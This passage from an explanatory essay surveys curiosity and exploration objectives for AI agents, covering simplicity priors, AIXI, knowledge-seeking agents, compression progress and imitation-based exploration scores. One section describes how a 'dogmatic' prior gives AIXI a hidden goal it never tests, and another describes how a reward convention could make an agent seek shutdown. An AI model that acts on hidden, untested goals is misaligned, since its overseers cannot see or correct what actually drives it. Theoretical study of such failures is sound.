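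Simplicity is a less arbitrary source of weights. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, weights each property by the length of the computer programs that can generate its set of objects. A program of length ℓ gets the weight

e^(−βℓ)

where β sets how strongly short programs count. When β is ln 2, a 10-bit program gets about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. As β grows, only the shortest program matters. As β falls to zero, all programs count almost equally and the differences between objects disappear, as in Watanabe's theorem. "Grey corridor" would normally have a shorter program than "second view of the corridor or red door", so this method supports the common-sense judgement. It still requires a value of β and a programming language, and the same issue arises for simplicity priors over all computable worlds.

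The weights can also come from the body. Two flowers that differ only in ultraviolet look the same to a person but different to a bee. Evolution had time to make such weightings useful. An animal that treated every tiger as an entirely new kind of thing, for example, would probably not survive for long. A robot's weighting comes from the sensors its designer fitted. Either weighting may be excellent, but judging that requires some idea of what the agent needs to do.

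### What bias-free search can find

If novelty needs a weighting, a neutral one would favour no outcome over another. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) calculates what a learning or search algorithm would lose by being neutral in this way.

They treat learning as a search through a finite set Ω for any member of a target set t. At each step, the algorithm queries one member of Ω, guided by information such as a training dataset. If the target has k members, random guessing succeeds on a fraction p = k/|Ω| of queries. The algorithm's *bias* towards the target is its average success rate minus p:

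Bias(D, t) = E_D[q(t, F)] − k/|Ω|

Here q is the success rate per query, F is the information the algorithm receives, and D is the distribution that F comes from. When the bias is zero, the algorithm does exactly as well as random guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition, so it isn't very informative by itself.

The biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero. Every member of Ω belongs to the same share of these targets, k/|Ω|, so however the algorithm distributes its queries, its average success over these targets is p. Suppose one of four rooms contains a prize, and an agent makes 70% of its visits to the first room and 10% to each of the others. Its bias is +0.45 towards the first room and −0.15 towards each of the others.

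This also limits how many targets an agent can be good at finding. Suppose one of 1,000 rooms contains a prize. At most ten rooms can each get at least 10% of the agent's visits, so the agent can succeed on at least 10% of its visits for at most ten of the prize's possible locations.

Montañez and colleagues connect their result to an older argument by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, that a learner without bias can't generalise beyond its training data. The argument also applies to surprise. Suppose two switches control a lamp. They have four settings, and the lamp could be on or off in each, so there are 16 possible rules. An agent that considers all the rules equally likely tries three settings and finds the lamp off each time. Two rules remain, one in which the fourth setting turns the lamp on and one in which it doesn't, so the agent will get one bit of surprise either way. With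 ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and even after the agent has tried 1,023 different settings and found the lamp off each time, it will still get one bit of surprise from the last. Only an agent that already favoured some rules, such as simple ones, would be more surprised if the lamp turned on than if it stayed off.

A learner can have such a bias without anyone stating it. Montañez and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained convolutional networks restored images about as well as trained ones, because the networks' structure already suited images. RE3's frozen random encoder benefits from similar structure.

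Some researchers object that such theorems matter little in practice because nobody has to solve every possible problem. Montañez and colleagues reply that their limits on the share of favourable problems also hold for smaller collections of problems. But the conservation result counts every target of a given size, and a designer who cares about only a few of them loses nothing if the agent is bad at finding the rest. That result rules out a curiosity reward that beats chance for every target, but not one that does well wherever people tend to put keys and doors.

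It also doesn't make unbiased exploration useless, because it measures success per query. An agent that visits each of 100 rooms once finds the prize on one visit in 100, the same rate as an agent that picks a room at random each time. But the first agent is certain to find the prize within 100 visits, while the second has a 37% chance of missing it. A reward for visiting new rooms can therefore be valuable even if it favours no room. To use it, the agent needs a list of rooms, or at least a rule for deciding whether two pictures show the same room.

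## Objectives built to avoid a designer's choices, and what they still assume

If surprise and novelty both need a prior, a designer who wants a neutral agent could look for a prior that excludes no possibility. The most ambitious candidate covers every world a computer program could describe. Researchers have used it to define agents that need no task, hand-picked features or teacher.

### A prior over every computable world

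In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to predict any sequence of observations by weighing all its computable explanations at once. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the facts, so every computable world gets some probability. William of Occam advised preferring the simplest theory, so simple worlds get more. The prior weight of a world ν is

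w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

Unlike a uniform prior, Solomonoff's prior stays approximately the same when somebody re-encodes or regroups the possibilities.

If μ is the true world, the total expected error of the predictions is at most K(μ) ln 2, even if the sequence never ends. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, that total is at most 693.

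The length of a program depends on the language, which theorists fix by choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A second machine can run the first machine's programs with the help of an interpreter, so

K₂(ν) ≤ K₁(ν) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on ν. If c is 500 bits, switching machines adds at most 347 to the bound on total error. For prediction in the long run, the choice of machine therefore matters little. But 500 bits can also change a world's prior weight by a factor of 2^500, which matters a great deal to an agent that has seen only a little. As Rathmanner and Hutter point out, for any short sequence and any continuation, somebody could pick a machine that predicts that continuation.

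They would exclude contrived machines by requiring a short interpreter on some standard machine, but they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on the standard and that looking for the most natural one would be circular.

Since no program can compute K exactly, working predictors have to approximate it. Context tree weighting, an efficient method, covers only worlds where the next observation depends on a limited number of recent ones, at least in its basic form, so the designer is again choosing the model class.

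### When the predictor has to act

The long-run guarantee weakens once predictions guide actions, because an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under Solomonoff's prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the prior as mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and lists AIXI's other assumptions as a computable environment and a stated time horizon or discounting scheme. Given these assumptions, no other agent has a higher expected reward *under that prior*.

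In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that for any computable policy π, such as walking in circles, they can construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts about half its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The other computable worlds share a much smaller weight, but none is ruled out.

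Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the ordinary worlds have 1% as much weight as the dogmatic one, where disobeying earns nothing. The expected value of disobeying is then at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, so the agent obeys if obeying has an expected value above 0.01. Its observations can't correct the belief, because the dogmatic world looks exactly like the ordinary ones to an agent that never disobeys.

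The reward formula is the same for every π, so the policy comes entirely from the prior. This is a clear theoretical case of a hidden goal. The example is contrived, but a rule against unnatural machines wouldn't reliably prevent it, because walking in circles is a simple policy and a machine whose prior makes the agent follow it needs only a short interpreter.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which an agent with a finite lifetime considers all policies equally good. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the reference machine. An agent can avoid some of these failures by exploring more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible world at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that world were real.

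Even a technical convention can act as a preference. In Solomonoff's scheme, the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that AIXI's usual formula treats the missing probability as a chance of death, followed by zero reward forever. An agent therefore avoids death if its rewards are all positive and seeks it if they are all negative. In an endless task, subtracting a constant from every reward would normally leave the best policy unchanged, but here it could make the agent seek death.

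### Agents that seek only knowledge

AIXI still needs someone to supply its rewards. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau replaces those rewards with the goal of exploring the world completely, to create a "completely autonomous agent that does not require a teacher".

Early knowledge-seeking agents got their reward from surprise. That works in a world without randomness, where expected surprise equals information gain, but not in a world with coin tosses or other noise.

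In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) reward an agent for information gain, under a prior based on Solomonoff's. They prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it couldn't escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

A knowledge-seeking agent should be harder to control with a dogmatic prior. In the example above, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to a permanent dead end, and testing this would yield up to 0.08 bits of information. Once the agent expects to learn less than that by walking in circles, it has a reason to disobey. AIXI never has this reason, because it values information only as a means to reward.

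The time horizon still affects what the agent investigates. Suppose it can answer only one of two questions, one that yields 1 bit immediately and another that yields 10 bits after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, the delayed answer is worth 0.48 bits now, so the agent takes the immediate one. With a factor of 0.99, the delayed answer is worth 3.7 bits, so the agent waits. Neither Solomonoff's prior nor the definition of information determines which factor to use.

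### Rewarding better compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding an agent for learning to describe its experience more briefly. Viteri and colleagues write this *compression progress* as

r_t = C(m_{t−1}, h_t) − C(m_t, h_t)

where h_t is everything the agent has recorded, m_{t−1} and m_t are its compression models before and after an update, and C is the length of the model plus the length of the record when described with it. If the agent stores a 1,000-bit pattern digit by digit and then finds a 30-bit rule that generates it, it earns 970. It earns nothing from noise that no rule can shorten, or from a pattern it has already mastered.

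The description language again enters through C, and a one-bit difference between languages can change the total reward from finite to infinite. Viteri and colleagues construct two languages that both meet the usual standard of being optimal up to a constant. In the first, the instruction to copy the model takes one bit, so the shortest description uses the whole record as the model. Because the record keeps growing, each update after the first earns at least one unit of reward, and every policy has an infinite total. In the second, copying takes two bits, so the shortest description uses an empty model, and the agent earns nothing after its first correction. The constant limits the difference between two description lengths, but it doesn't limit the total reward, because that difference can be added again at every step.

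They also prove that one kind of failure can occur whatever language is chosen. An agent has two buttons. One reveals a hidden bit about how the world works, and the other produces a random bit. Whichever it presses first, every later observation repeats that bit. The records are statistically the same whichever button produced the bit, so a compressor with no information about which button is which gives each policy the same expected reward under both arrangements of the buttons. At least one optimal policy therefore presses the uninformative button under one arrangement and learns nothing. Other policies may earn just as much while learning the hidden bit, and building knowledge of the buttons into the compressor could change the result.

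Because computing power is limited, the designer must also choose how strong the compressor is. A weak compressor treats a long pseudorandom sequence as noise until somebody gives it the short seed that generates the sequence, and then it makes enormous progress. A stronger compressor might have found the seed without help.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proposes another objective, interactivity, which rewards an algorithmic form of mutual information between an agent's past inputs and its future outputs. It isn't meant to produce an accurate model of the world. But it measures information by program length, so it also needs a reference machine.

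### The case for a general preference for simplicity

The examples of bad machines show what could go wrong, but they don't show that ordinary machines have the same problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that a preference for simplicity is useful almost everywhere and doesn't need tailoring to the problem. The theorems about bias-free learning treat all possible datasets as equally likely, and nearly all of those are incompressible noise. Real datasets are highly compressible, so a learner that favours short descriptions has an advantage on many of them.

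In one experiment, they converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on them. Although the columns had no spatial arrangement to exploit, the networks still generalised well, mostly because of their simplicity.

In another experiment, the researchers generated number sequences from short formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. Even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probability to repetitive sequences than to irregular ones.

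This is good evidence that a single prior can serve many purposes, and it makes it less likely that every prior must have a particular task built in. A preference for short programs doesn't specify a goal such as "find the key" or "keep the ball in play". The results do depend on the languages used in the experiments. The formulas, for instance, used only addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. But a slightly different set of operations probably wouldn't reverse the result.

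Goldblum and colleagues also argue that data can replace much of a designer's judgement. If a researcher tested 100 million models on 20,000 labelled examples and picked the best, its error on those examples would differ from its error on new data by less than 3.4 percentage points, with over 99% probability. An agent without a task has no labels. It could test its predictions on observations it had held back, but it would still have to measure the accuracy of those predictions on some set of features.

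All these experiments concern prediction, but an agent also has to decide what to look at, and a general prior can rank the options. Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent can open only one of two boxes. The two hypotheses about the first box have programs of 10 and 11 bits, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent expects to gain 0.92 bits of information by opening it. The two hypotheses about the second box have programs of 10 and 30 bits, so the agent is nearly certain which is true and expects to gain only about 0.00002 bits. It therefore opens the first box. In a language where the unlikely hypothesis had a 10-bit program, the agent would expect to gain a full bit from the second box and would open that one instead. The choice of language can therefore change what the agent investigates, even if neither language was designed with a goal in mind.

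### Comparing what agents could have learned

A different approach is to define good exploration first and then check which rewards produce it. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues did this by asking whether the record from one policy could substitute for the record from another. In their main example, the alarm machine, the agent chooses at startup between inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and play, which keeps the display running. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

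The comparison uses a *decoder*, a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns one agent's record into an imitation of another's. The decoder has to work in every possible world without knowing which one is real. The error in imitating a target T from a record E is

δ(E, T) = inf_G sup_Q d(G(E_Q), T_Q)

Here Q is a possible world, E_Q and T_Q are the distributions of the record and the target in that world, and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The formula measures the best decoder G by its performance in the world where it does worst. One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, it can imitate every finite stretch of the other's record to any desired accuracy.

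Inspection passes this test against play because the decoder can copy the alarm readings, follow the playing agent's rule for pressing buttons, and fill in the display with coin flips, because the display's behaviour is known. Play fails against inspection because the decoder would have to supply the startup answer. However long the agent has listened in silence, the alarm may still be about to ring, so the decoder can only guess, with an error of 1/2. An agent that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2.

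Under this measure of exploration, a noisy display no longer attracts the agent. Known randomness adds nothing to the measure because anyone can simulate it. As with mutual information, relabelling the observations doesn't change the value.

An agent rewarded for surprise chooses play, the opposite of what the criterion recommends. At startup, both modes bring 2 bits of surprise. The next display reading brings 1 bit in play and none in inspection, and the first alarm reading brings 0.81 bits in play and 0.5 in inspection. Play never falls behind later, so the agent prefers it with every discount factor. The table compares the best policies for several rewards with the best possible exploration. Some of the results come from separate small worlds, so the errors can't be used to rank the rewards against each other.

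| Reward | World | What the best policies do | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, discounted | Alarm | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, discounted | Alarm | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Information gain, discounted | Alarm | Always inspect | 0 |
| Information gain, undiscounted total | Alarm | Anything | 0 to 1/2 |
| Absolute change in beliefs, discount factor 0.9 or higher | Four hidden bits | Learn three bits one at a time | 1/2 |
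| State entropy | Three states | Move at random instead of testing | 1/2 |
| DIAYN | Five states | Read the hidden bit at most half the time | 1/4 to 1/2 |

In the world with four hidden bits, the agent can learn all four at once or three of them one after another. If the reward is the total change in its probabilities, the agent gets 1 for each bit learned separately, or 3 in total, but only 1.875 for learning all four at once, so it prefers to learn three. Information gain gives 4 bits for learning all four and at most 3 for learning three, so it reverses the preference. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the designer chose to measure a change in its beliefs.

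State entropy fails for a different reason. In its example, testing always leads to one particular state, and the agent can learn how the world works from which state it reaches. A random move leads to either of two states with equal probability, so it spreads visits more evenly and scores higher, but the agent learns nothing from it.

The undiscounted result for the alarm is more debatable. Every policy eventually collects the same 2 bits on average, because a long silence makes an alarm very unlikely. After ten silent readings, an agent with the study's prior gives an alarm a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The error stays at 1/2 only because the criterion uses the worst possible world, however improbable. Someone who trusts the prior could reasonably say the playing agent has missed almost nothing.

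### A theorem for finitely many worlds

When there are finitely many worlds and each has a nonzero prior probability, a small enough average error guarantees a small error in every world. If the least likely world has a probability of 1%, a decoder with an average error of 0.0001 has an error of at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01 in any world. With infinitely many worlds, there may be no smallest probability, so this guarantee can fail.

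Viteri and colleagues use this to prove a general result. Suppose there are also finitely many actions and observations, and the agent's total undiscounted reward is the expected increase in Ψ(p), where p lists its probabilities for the possible worlds. If Ψ is continuous and strictly convex, a policy that is strictly better at exploring always earns more reward. Information gain and the Brier reward, which is based on squared changes in the probabilities, both meet this condition. If some policy can imitate all the others, the best policies are exactly those that can do so.

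This is the strongest positive result for a neutral objective. It covers any finite set of worlds and doesn't require the agent to identify the real one. The extension to infinite sets needs additional conditions, which the alarm doesn't meet.

### A score for any set of worlds

For other cases, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from the imitation errors:

J_w(π) = 1 − Σ_j w_j ℓ_j(π)

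The targets form an infinite list of experiments the agent could have run, chosen so that every possible experiment has a close match on the list. The term ℓ_j(π) is the error that remains when policy π imitates target j with unlimited time to collect its record. The weights w_j are positive and sum to one. Any strict improvement in exploration lowers at least one error and raises none, so it always raises the score. The best policies on the alarm always inspect.

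The weights matter when no policy can learn everything. In the world where the agent can read only one of two hidden bits, a policy that reads the first with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2 on the first bit and s/2 on the second. Changing s therefore lowers one error only by raising the other. Leaving aside the other targets, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.8 for reading the first bit and 0.7 for reading the second. Swapping the weights makes reading the second bit the better choice.

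A designer can't avoid this by treating all targets equally. Infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to one, so some experiments must count for less than others.

The list of targets also depends on the interface, since it contains only experiments the agent could perform with its own actions and sensors. A robot without a thermometer is not penalised for failing to learn about temperature. The designer also has to specify which worlds are possible. For example, if the display's colours might be biased, an inspecting agent can no longer imitate the display, and neither mode is strictly better.

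There is also no general way to compute such a score. Suppose a policy runs a computer program one step at a time and reads a hidden bit only if the program stops. If the program stops, even after a billion years, the policy should get the same score as one that reads the bit immediately. If it never stops, the policy should get the same score as one that never reads the bit. A method that could calculate every policy's score to any accuracy could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The problem applies to any objective that follows the criterion and scores reading the bit higher than never reading it, though an agent could still calculate scores in restricted settings.

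Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions on 22 sets of four or eight worlds, with agents that took three steps. Minimising the average imitation error over 128 targets gave a lower worst-case error on four-step experiments than maximising the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. Another method minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the first method. It beat the first method in 15 sets and lost in six. In 21 of these 22 comparisons, neither agent's record could fully imitate the other's, so each had learned something the other hadn't. The researchers designed this analysis after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a fixed plan produced no wins over the Brier reward. The score may be useful as a definition, but there is little evidence yet that it makes a better training objective.

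### When a belief acts as a goal

Evidence can correct a prior, which concerns what is likely, but it can't refute a preference, which concerns what should happen. After a dry week, an agent that both expected and wanted rain will change its forecast but still want rain.

A prior acts most directly as a preference when the reward is calculated from it, as with the animals in the dark-room exchange and the agents that stacked *Tetris* pieces to match a picture loaded into their memory.

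The dogmatic prior, by contrast, is a belief about consequences that could turn out to be false. It acts as a goal because the agent never does anything that would test it. Forcing the agent to disobey once could distinguish this belief from a preference. If the agent then received any reward, it would know that it wasn't in the dogmatic world and would abandon the dogma at once. An agent that liked walking in circles would go back to doing so.

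How much an honest, general prior affects what an agent learns depends on how many chances the agent has to explore. A robot that can open every box, repeat every experiment and wait as long as it likes will eventually investigate the same things under many different priors, though in a different order. If its battery lasts for only one trip, or opening one box locks the other, that order determines what it never finds out. The designer may have meant the prior only to describe which worlds are likely, but in that situation it also affects which box the robot opens.
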